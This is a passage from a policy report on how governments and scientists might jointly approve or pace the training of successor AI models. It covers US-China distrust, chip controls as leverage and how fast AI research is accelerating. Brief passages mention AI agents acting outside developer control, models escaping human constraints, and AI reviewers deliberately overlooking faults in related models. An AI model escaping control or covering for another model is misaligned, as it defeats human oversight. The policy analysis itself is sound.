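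Clymer and colleagues, some of them Safe AI Forum staff, concede that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". One of their minimum safeguards is that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. That would still leave the decision with the company. A stricter rule might require an approver from outside the research team who can refuse the training run and explain, without help from AI agents, what has changed since the last model.

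### The public calls

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which came out in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Yao, Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. They want governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December. The campaign gives the Beijing line as an example but deliberately endorses no particular line. The call names no authority, but in their FAQ the organisers suggest a treaty, national licensing and an international body modelled on the IAEA to check compliance.

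A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. It now has 71,390 signatures. It does not specify who would judge whether either condition has been met, and it would allow any successor short of superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, and others criticised the statement for not detailing how to carry out a ban, while the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that such statements motivate people to work out the details.

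AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued in September 2026 by the organisers of the *Global Call* and another group, is more specific. It objects that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on self-improvement. The signatories want a common threshold that outsiders verify, and an independent authority with power over both the internal use and the release of the most capable systems.

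| Text | What it would limit | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | Any human, on a literal reading |
| IDAIS, Venice | Further training above early-warning thresholds | Possibly independent experts, if a state requires it |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Whatever governments agree on | Unnamed in the call; the organisers suggest national regulators and an international verifier |
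| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | Unnamed |
| AI Safety Connect | Recursive self-improvement | An independent authority that governments would have to empower |

### Influence on governments

No law or treaty so far requires the human approval that the scientists asked for in Beijing. The lists of signatories are the clearest evidence of a link to governments. An official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority signed in Venice. According to a list from IDAIS, two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. They can share ideas with their governments, but their signatures do not commit their employers.

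Less evidence is available about the private meetings. After the Beijing dialogue, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* claimed that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the statement, but it did not name them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in July 2025. The meetings probably took place as described, but officials can politely express enthusiasm without committing to anything.

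The scientists' dialogues may have influenced company commitments. Two months after the Beijing meeting, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, told the intergovernmental summit in Seoul that there was an "urgent need" for consensus on red lines. Companies made commitments at the summit that centre on setting such lines for themselves, as Singer (2025) explains in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. These lines are the part of the commitments most relevant to successor training. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign, and its chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. This suggests a link, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies with capability thresholds before the Beijing meeting. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made similar safety promises through CAICT. Singer notes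 that these did not centre on red lines, possibly because the government did not want to seem too restrictive.

The best independent evidence comes from the Carnegie Endowment, which found in 2025 that Chinese experts' participation in international meetings and statements helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though secondary to economic growth. Some of these experts then helped create China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. But Carnegie's examples are the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and a statement on extinction risk, so the finding is stronger evidence for the influence of unofficial contact in general than for that of the Beijing red lines.

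Outside China, the language of red lines has spread further than the approval rule. IISD reports that Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities for AI in July 2026. That September, leaders called for an oversight body and mandatory testing in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission supported the appeal at its launch. The Venice scientists had also wanted mandatory testing, but that doesn't show that the leaders got the idea from them.

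The *Global Call*'s organisers report contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in six months, but these figures don't measure whether the work had any effect. The organisers also list Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have supported "binding international guardrails", which is hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's repeated rejection of global regulation.

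### How much the agreement is worth

The signatories aren't a representative sample of scientists or countries. The organisers invite people who already take extreme risks seriously, and few participants come from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. None of the listed Beijing signatories worked for a leading American developer, although Anthropic's Sam Bowman signed in Venice and Shanghai. Many governments also have different priorities from the signatories. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that, in submissions to the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building national capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. These differences weaken any claim to speak for world opinion, but they matter less if the aim is a good technical definition of approval, which a small group can write.

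Chinese participants may also be less free to disagree with their government. Singer describes closer ties between industry and the state in China than in the West, and CAICT is a body under a ministry. Those ties also make their participation useful, since a purely independent group would have less access to officials. Their signatures are modest evidence that Beijing tolerates the wording, but not that it would let a foreign inspector stop a Chinese training run.

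The most serious problem is that the signatories could agree on "human approval" without agreeing on who gives it. An American signatory might have meant approval by a company's safety committee, while a Chinese signatory might have meant a filing with a ministry. The Venice statement narrowed this gap somewhat, but the London meeting did not narrow it further. The participants could find out how much they agree by each reviewing the same fictional application to train a successor model and deciding separately whether the run should go ahead and who would have the right to stop it.

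## Distrust and official talks between the United States and China

At a meeting in Beijing, American and Chinese scientists could agree on a red line partly because none of them had to enforce it. Their governments would have to enforce it, and each suspects that the other would use an agreement on AI training to get ahead.

### What each side fears

The most obvious fear is that the other side will keep training in secret while one's own developers wait. Americans tend to imagine a hidden state project in China, and some Chinese researchers imagine something similar in the United States. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in May the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on its classified networks. It infers that leading AI research is moving into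 places outsiders can't see. The inference is somewhat weak, because using a model on a classified network isn't the same as training one there, but Beijing would find it hard to check.

Inspections would reduce this fear but create another, because an inspector who can read training code can also steal it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents met in November amid allegations of Chinese spying connected to the American chipmaker Nvidia. The Fudan researchers cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the US National Security Agency to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. Beijing would probably treat any evaluator with ties to such a company as an intelligence officer.

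A limit on training can also preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the best American model scores 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the best Chinese model 156, and both countries agree that scores may rise by no more than 10 points a year. If both improve at the maximum rate, China stays 14 points behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If they also agree on a ceiling of 190, American developers would reach it in 2 years and Chinese developers in 3.4, after which they would be level. A rule that looks neutral can therefore determine who stays ahead, and Washington would probably dislike the ceiling as much as Beijing would dislike the growth limit alone.

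The history of arms control may not reassure Beijing either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American who met Communist Party advisers and laboratory directors there recalls telling his counterpart that Washington and Moscow needed over ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to start working together on nuclear risks. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. This is one remark by an unnamed person, but it suggests that the precedents Anthropic and others cite may sound like a warning in China.

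Each side also suspects that the other's talk of safety is a cover. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. American officials sometimes give China reason for this suspicion. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The danger may well be real, but keeping that lead would also benefit American companies.

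### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official contact between the United States and China on AI safety stopped for about two years before the governments decided to resume it. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The Washington summit later that month gave the dialogue formal status. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. Both governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another session, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November", while China's State Council wrote "in November". The White House also said that the two sides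 had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term the Chinese announcement did not use. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and how much each side would tell the other.

In early November, Bessent still described the warning channel as something the two countries were setting up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

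Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year, and their accounts of it differ in emphasis. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

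The American side reported more. Back in Washington on November 20, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails for AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). He didn't explain what the guardrails would restrict. The same day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much narrower promise. The agreement has a precedent in the accord Joe Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that accord as a modest starting point for further cooperation.

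It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. A November 24 commentary for Caixin by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session or any results by early December.

These measures are far from shared approval of successor training. Neither government has publicly promised to tell the other before a training run begins, show it evidence about the run, or wait for an answer. The incident channel operates only after something has gone wrong. The promise about military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI, so it doesn't restrict which successors a company can train. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, but those requirements would still apply after training.

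### Chinese views of the danger

Chinese institutions disagree about how close self-improving AI is and what to do about it. The strongest official warning is probably an essay on the challenges of global AI governance, published in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay shows that the leadership is willing to see these worries in print, but it doesn't commit the government to a policy.

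Chinese diplomats are mainly concerned with where countries should negotiate. In September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo answered that China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" and called the talks with the United States an "important pathway". This position would allow for a bilateral deal, but Beijing would probably resist one in which the two powers seemed to be deciding for everyone else.

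The Fudan researchers are much more sceptical than Qiushi. They accept that governance could fall behind the technology, but object to Anthropic's proposal on practical grounds. They argue that participants couldn't verify a pause, that AI would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated one, and that it wouldn't cover thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers. Above all, they think companies can't arrange a pause that governments don't want, and they write that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities".

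The researchers also question Anthropic's motives. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, published its proposal on June 4 and released a new frontier model on June 9. They argue that Anthropic's refusals to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons mostly protect the American public and leave foreign intelligence work largely unrestricted. They conclude that a pause led by companies could become a "rhetorical tool in state competition".

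Parts of the critique are persuasive. A foreign government has no reason to trust restrictions that mainly protect Americans, and the timing invites suspicion. The point about start-ups and universities is weaker, because few of them could assemble the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs. Anthropic has also since delayed its next model by six weeks, which is some evidence that its warnings were not only marketing. The critique is a limited guide to Chinese opinion, because much of its case against the technical claims comes from Westerners such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun. It also rejects Anthropic's plan without proposing another way to restrain successor training.

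The leaders of China's AI companies seem to have said less in public about self-improving models than their American counterparts, and their statements vary. Zhipu's chief executive signed the scientists' red line in 2024. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that general AI was only a starting point, and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass humans in every respect. Some Chinese scientists have long been hopeful about self-improving AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises a paper from about 2015 that predicted machines would improve themselves recursively and expressed the hope that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than people are. An agreement on successor training would have to bind companies in both China and the United States whose leaders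 may see self-improvement as the goal.

### The American case for leading first

Anthropic argues that democracies should lead in AI, and Amodei's plan for pacing follows from this. Democratic countries would first agree on common limits and then coordinate with China, while keeping export controls on chips in place during the talks. When he announced Anthropic's slowdown in September, Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

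A lead gives the leader time to be careful. If democracies slow down and China doesn't, the time until China catches up is

lead ÷ (China's speed − the democracies' speed)

With a six-month lead, democracies that slow to half speed would have 12 months before China caught up, or 20 months if export controls cut China's speed to 80% of normal. This assumes that the two sides progress independently. In practice, Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and papers, so a slower American frontier might slow them too and make the lead last longer.

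The chip controls in Amodei's plan give democracies more time, but they are also the main reason Beijing suspects the talks. By the plan's last step, China would already have watched its rivals agree on rules without it and restrict its access to chips. Amodei would answer that China is more likely to negotiate seriously if it can't win by waiting. Both claims are hard to test in advance.

Other critics doubt that the race with China explains the companies' behaviour at all. Thorbecke writes that American AI leaders point to China as the reason they can't stop, although since ChatGPT "the fiercest pressure comes from one another". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google time their releases against each other, and Chinese models have generally been some months behind, so competition at home better explains much of the hurry so far. China might still catch up if the Americans stopped. However, the claim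 that Beijing would race through any pause is unproven, because Washington has never publicly offered it a mutual one.

Trump has played down the need to slow development, telling reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but find it very difficult to take aggressive action together because of the value they attach to AI in global competition.

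### Chip controls as a bargaining tool

The United States has already used its chip controls to bargain, mostly over money and trade. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling certain advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it also approved sales of the more capable H200, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026).

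Each country has responded to pressure from the other. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes an October 2025 bargain in which Washington suspended a rule that extended its export controls to unlisted subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing paused its restrictions on rare earths, metals that Western manufacturers depend on. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupting trade had softened American policy, and that China didn't want the chips it was being offered.

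In November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. Bessent said there had been few orders because China was trying to build its own supply, and that it was probably "many years behind". Chinese companies had earlier ordered a reported two million or more H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. The article proposes matching the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing power. This might be sensible export policy, but it is close to what Beijing says it fears.

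Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats recursive self-improvement as central to the dispute. In early December, it described Washington as choosing between bargaining with the controls and strictly enforcing them, but called a middle path more likely than either.

### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

One proposal would use this kind of pressure to get an agreement on AI itself. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published in Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The obvious targets are chips and rented computing power, although Washington could also threaten other trade.

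Some invented numbers help to show when such a threat could work. Say that racing with normal trade is worth 3 to China, racing while the United States throttles it is worth 1, and a mutual deal is worth 2. If China thinks the United States will carry out its threat with probability q, refusing the deal is worth

3 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 3 − 2q

The deal is better when q is above 50%. But a deal that kept China in second place might be worth only 0.5, which is less than racing under full pressure, so no threat would make China prefer it. So Goldstein and Salib are probably right that the terms have to give China a chance to catch up.

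China also has to believe that the pressure will stop if it signs. Suppose China thinks there is a probability s that the United States will throttle it even if it signs, which would make the deal worth nothing. The deal's expected value is then 2 × (1 − s). If the threat is 80% credible, refusing is worth 1.4, so China does better to sign only if s is below 30%. If China thinks throttling is equally likely whether it signs or not, it always does better to refuse, however credible the threat is.

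This is the weakest part of the proposal in practice. American chip policy has loosened and tightened within about a year, and the latest restrictions came just before a friendly summit. Beijing could easily conclude that the controls depend on politics in Washington and that China's behaviour on AI safety would make little difference. Written terms would help, such as a schedule that releases a set number of chips after each successful inspection. But those chips would also help China train AI models, so Washington would be reluctant to release many before it trusted the inspections.

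China could also respond by restricting rare earth exports again, as it did in 2025. It could put more money into its own chips. If that raised the value of racing under pressure from 1 to 2, even a completely credible threat would no longer make the deal better than refusing. Or it could wait, since it keeps the chips it has already bought. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, and its future may depend on a meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in mid-December. A new threat could therefore endanger the truce as well as AI cooperation.

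Thorbecke argues for the opposite approach, keeping the safety talks separate from the economic contest because existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". That would address Yuyuan Tantian's complaint, but the first session has already taken place inside the trade negotiations. Separation would also rule out the most obvious thing Washington could offer, which is access to chips. A reasonable compromise might be to exchange incident reports unconditionally and offer access to chips only in return for commitments that require China to give something up, such as limits on training.

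### First steps and the trust they need

The two governments could start with something smaller than a veto. Their options differ in what each side has to believe about the other:

| Step | What each side has to believe | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | The other will report serious incidents | Either can keep quiet about an embarrassing one |
| Shared tests | The other tested its strongest model properly | Results may reveal weaknesses or military abilities |
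| Matched waiting periods | The other isn't using its new model for research during the wait | One side waits while the other carries on |
| Observers | The other's observers aren't spies, and its reviews aren't staged | Theft of research secrets |
| Reciprocal refusal rights | The other will refuse only dangerous runs and will obey refusals itself | Refusals for political or commercial advantage |

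Incident notices require the least trust, because a government can use the notices it receives even if it suspects that the sender is hiding others. The governments would still have to define an incident. For example, it's unclear whether the September agreement would have required Washington to tell Beijing about the July attack by OpenAI's agents. A workable rule might cover any case in which a model acts outside its developer's control and reaches computers abroad. Reporting these cases wouldn't reveal how developers train their models.

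MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes starting with information about AI risks and ways to assess them, without expecting an agreement. That could lead to shared tests, in which each country would run the same questions on its own models and report only whether a model had passed a given level. Tests of research ability would be the most relevant to successor training, but a country that reported a high score would also reveal how far ahead it was. Both sides might prefer to start with a danger neither wants, such as models helping terrorists with biological weapons.

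Matched waiting periods would be the first step to slow successor training. They wouldn't slow both countries equally because, as with the wait Amodei proposes for American companies, the delay depends on how much the new model speeds up research. A 60-day wait would delay the Americans by 30 days if their new model halved development time, but the Chinese by only 15 if theirs cut it by a quarter. The leading country would probably lose more time, so China might welcome the arrangement, and American officials could reasonably ask for something in return.

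Neither country could easily tell whether the other was waiting, because the forbidden activity is ordinary research inside a company. Observers would help, so the governments may have to accept them before matching waiting periods can work, even though admitting observers requires more trust in one respect. The governments could start by letting officials from a third country confirm only that a developer had kept its new model away from its research staff and agents. This would limit what either rival could steal and give each government some experience of letting outsiders into its laboratories.

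Reciprocal refusal rights would require every kind of trust listed in the table at once. Each government would have to show its rival enough about a planned training run to justify it, accept a refusal it thought was wrong, and believe that the rival was doing the same. The United States and China have so far agreed to warn each other about incidents but have not publicly agreed on what counts as one, so neither has much reason yet to trust the other with the right to refuse its training runs.

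## Whether joint decisions can keep pace with automated research

Building that much trust would take time, and AI research would continue in the meantime. Governments would face separate delays in negotiating an agreement, changing its rules as the technology changes, and deciding each application to train a successor. Negotiating the creation of an agency could take years, even if the agency could then answer an application within weeks.

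### How fast models are improving

The evaluation group METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has the model attempt the same tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

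A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that the people timed are new to the task, so they need longer than someone who already knows the project. Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the remaining human work. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that a model that needs help less often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

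The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data under different assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measurements are especially weak for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

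Whether the trend carries over to real research is less certain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

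METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The same analysis across all developers gives only 1.4 times the earlier pace, so Anthropic may not be typical.

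### Converting delay into progress

At METR's rate, the number of doublings during a delay is

delay in months ÷ 3.6

Time horizons would grow about 1.8-fold during a 90-day review (about 0.8 doublings) and about 1,000-fold during a three-year negotiation (10 doublings).

The second figure is an illustration, not a forecast. METR's earlier data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months, and at that rate they would grow only 35-fold in three years. Multiplying today's 27 hours by 1,000 gives tasks that would take a person about 14 years, and METR has no tasks close to that long. Such a model also wouldn't be 1,000 times as capable in any ordinary sense. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

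In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. Those randomly assigned to Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6, a model about four months older, got in eight. The study covered only one easily scored task, but it suggests that missing one generation of models can slow research a good deal.

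The calculation assumes that everyone keeps working during the delay. A binding pause changes this. If progress continues at a share *s* of its normal speed, the number of doublings is

*s* × delay in months ÷ 3.6

With a complete halt, *s* is zero and the frontier does not advance, however long the review takes. A cap on training compute would not stop progress completely because, as Finke notes, better data and algorithms would still improve models. If a cap cut progress to a quarter of its normal speed, three years would bring 2.5 doublings, or about a sixfold increase instead of a 1,000-fold one. If only one developer has to wait, its rivals still advance by 0.8 of a doubling in 90 days.

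### How long joint decisions have taken

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent because it took 12 years to negotiate, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Diplomats adopted the text in September 1992, but it didn't take effect until April 1997, 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. Having fewer parties would help only somewhat. The INF Treaty had two and still took about six years from the first talks to the signing, including a break of more than a year.

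Changing the rules of an existing agreement can be much faster. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying anything new. Members must receive the proposal six months before they meet. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and other countries. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

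In practice this takes a little longer. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), adopted on June 29, 1990, took effect on March 7, 1991. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), members adopted another set on December 7, 1995, which took effect on August 5, 1996. Each set took effect about eight months after adoption, or about 14 months counting the advance notice.

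An AI agreement could let its members lower a compute threshold in the same way, with much shorter periods. But the Montreal shortcut doesn't cover new chemicals. Governments agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons in October 2016, but the amendment took effect only in January 2019, and only for countries that had ratified it. An AI treaty that covered only training might likewise need a slow amendment before it could limit how many AI agents do research. The methyl bromide case suggests that American courts also might not enforce a later adjustment unless Congress had provided for it.

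The quickest example comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States and Russia agreed on September 14, 2013 to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Thirteen days later, OPCW (2013) announced that its 41-member Executive Council had approved an accelerated programme, with inspections to begin on October 1. Syria joined the convention on the day of the agreement, but OPCW's *Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force* (2013) records that its membership took effect only on October 14. Inspections could start before then because Syria had agreed to apply the convention's rules provisionally.

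The Council moved fast because the two most important governments had already settled the matter and the OPCW had rules and inspectors in place. Syria was also weak and threatened with American military strikes. The case shows that an international body can decide within two weeks, but not that it could do so against the wishes of the United States or China.

National regulators aren't necessarily faster. Amodei puts the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years, though much of that goes into clinical trials. The table converts these and some earlier examples into doublings:

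| Decision | Kind of delay | Time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention | Negotiation | 12 years | 40 |
| Bringing it into force | Negotiation | 4 years 7 months | 15 |
| Tightening Montreal Protocol limits | Rule change | About 14 months | 4 |
| Starting inspections in Syria | Single decision | 17 days | 0.2 |
| US and European drug pipeline | Single decision, including trials | 7–8 years | 23–27 |
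| European review of the 737 MAX | Single decision | About 20 months | 6 |
| Lifting the US order against Anthropic | Single decision | 18 days | 0.2 |

The speed of a single decision seems to depend more on how much evidence the body has to examine and whether the powerful parties agree than on whether the body is national or international. The US Commerce Department and the OPCW both acted within weeks, while European aviation officials took 20 months to examine an aircraft thoroughly.

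### Deciding one application faster

Reviewing a successor model properly takes time. METR says measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, because researchers have to set up the tools, repair broken tasks and check whether the model cheated. Its assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

The evidence may be old by then. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this on November 5, 113 days (about one doubling) later. A warning that comes a generation late is of limited use if the company has been using the model in its research all along.

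Permanent technical staff would remove part of the delay. The OPCW planned to send its first team to Syria three days after the Council's decision, which would have been impossible if it had needed to recruit inspectors first. It still needed extra capacity, which it planned to get from former staff and voluntary contributions from member states, according to The Trench's *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction*. An AI agency might not need many reviewers. Twenty assessments a year on the scale of METR's would take about 550 person-weeks, or the work of roughly a dozen people. Full approval reviews would probably need several times as many people. Staff who examined the same few companies for years might also grow too close to them or become targets for foreign spies.

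The agency's council could also delegate ordinary decisions to these staff, as WHO does when its scientific subcommittee reviews individual smallpox experiments. Diplomats would then not have to meet over every application. But a government might refuse to let an official it didn't choose stop a strategic programme. As a compromise, the council could have ten days to reverse each decision, and the developer could be forbidden to start until those ten days had passed.

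Some applications might not need an individual decision. The agency could approve a range in advance, for example any run that used at most 20% more compute than the developer's last approved model. But six successive increases of 20% would nearly triple the compute (1.2^6 ≈ 3) without any run leaving the range, so the agency would also need to limit the total increase each year. It would also have to suspend the range if a new training method made compute a poor guide to capability.

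A treaty could also lower its limits automatically. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the ceiling could fall by about 9% a month without another vote. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would then drop to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. This avoids repeated negotiation, but if the assumed rate is wrong, the error grows every month. A ceiling that falls too fast could eventually restrict harmless research, and one that falls too slowly would let dangerous models through.

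Deadlines need a rule for what happens when the agency misses them. Some existing systems approve the application by default, which would let a developer overwhelm reviewers with documents and wait. Refusal by default removes that incentive and would suit frontier runs better. But it doesn't make the agency faster, and a government that wanted to block a rival could keep the agency understaffed. The drafters could require written reasons for every missed deadline and keep default approval for small runs.

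AI-assisted review is probably the only way to examine the work of tens of thousands of agents. Automated reviewers can flag forbidden experiments in code, but AI seems much less suited to deciding what to test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

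Reviewers who used AI to keep pace would rely on the kind of system they were supposed to judge. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous changes. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of those changes. If similar training has given them the same blind spots, both may miss the full 10%. A model might also deliberately overlook faults in a closely related model. The agency could use models from different developers, plant known faults to see which ones the models catch, and have people check a random sample, but the human checks would take time.

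A review would take about a month, or 0.3 of a doubling, if staff had permanent access to the company and the schedule allowed five days for automated checks, two weeks for tests and ten days for objections. This may be realistic for a developer whose earlier models the staff already know. For an unfamiliar training method, METR's 11 weeks look more plausible.

### Would the rules be obsolete before they took effect?

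The Fudan University researchers warn that AI would advance faster than a treaty could be negotiated, whereas conventional arms control covers technologically stable weapons. This is a good argument against writing detailed technical limits into a treaty, but a weaker one against a short treaty that sets out who decides and how, and leaves the limits to an agency that can change them. Even a short treaty takes time, though, and the developers haven't agreed on what pacing would restrict. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, list capabilities, computing power and the division of resources between current and new models as possibilities. Leicht also thinks Congress is unlikely to act in time.

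Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If that is right, even a one-year negotiation would be too slow unless developers paused during the talks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did something similar in late 1958, when they suspended nuclear tests without a treaty while they negotiated a ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, before they had reached an agreement. An informal halt can therefore give negotiators time, but governments can't count on it to last. Leicht points out that companies that tried to arrange a halt themselves might also face antitrust objections.

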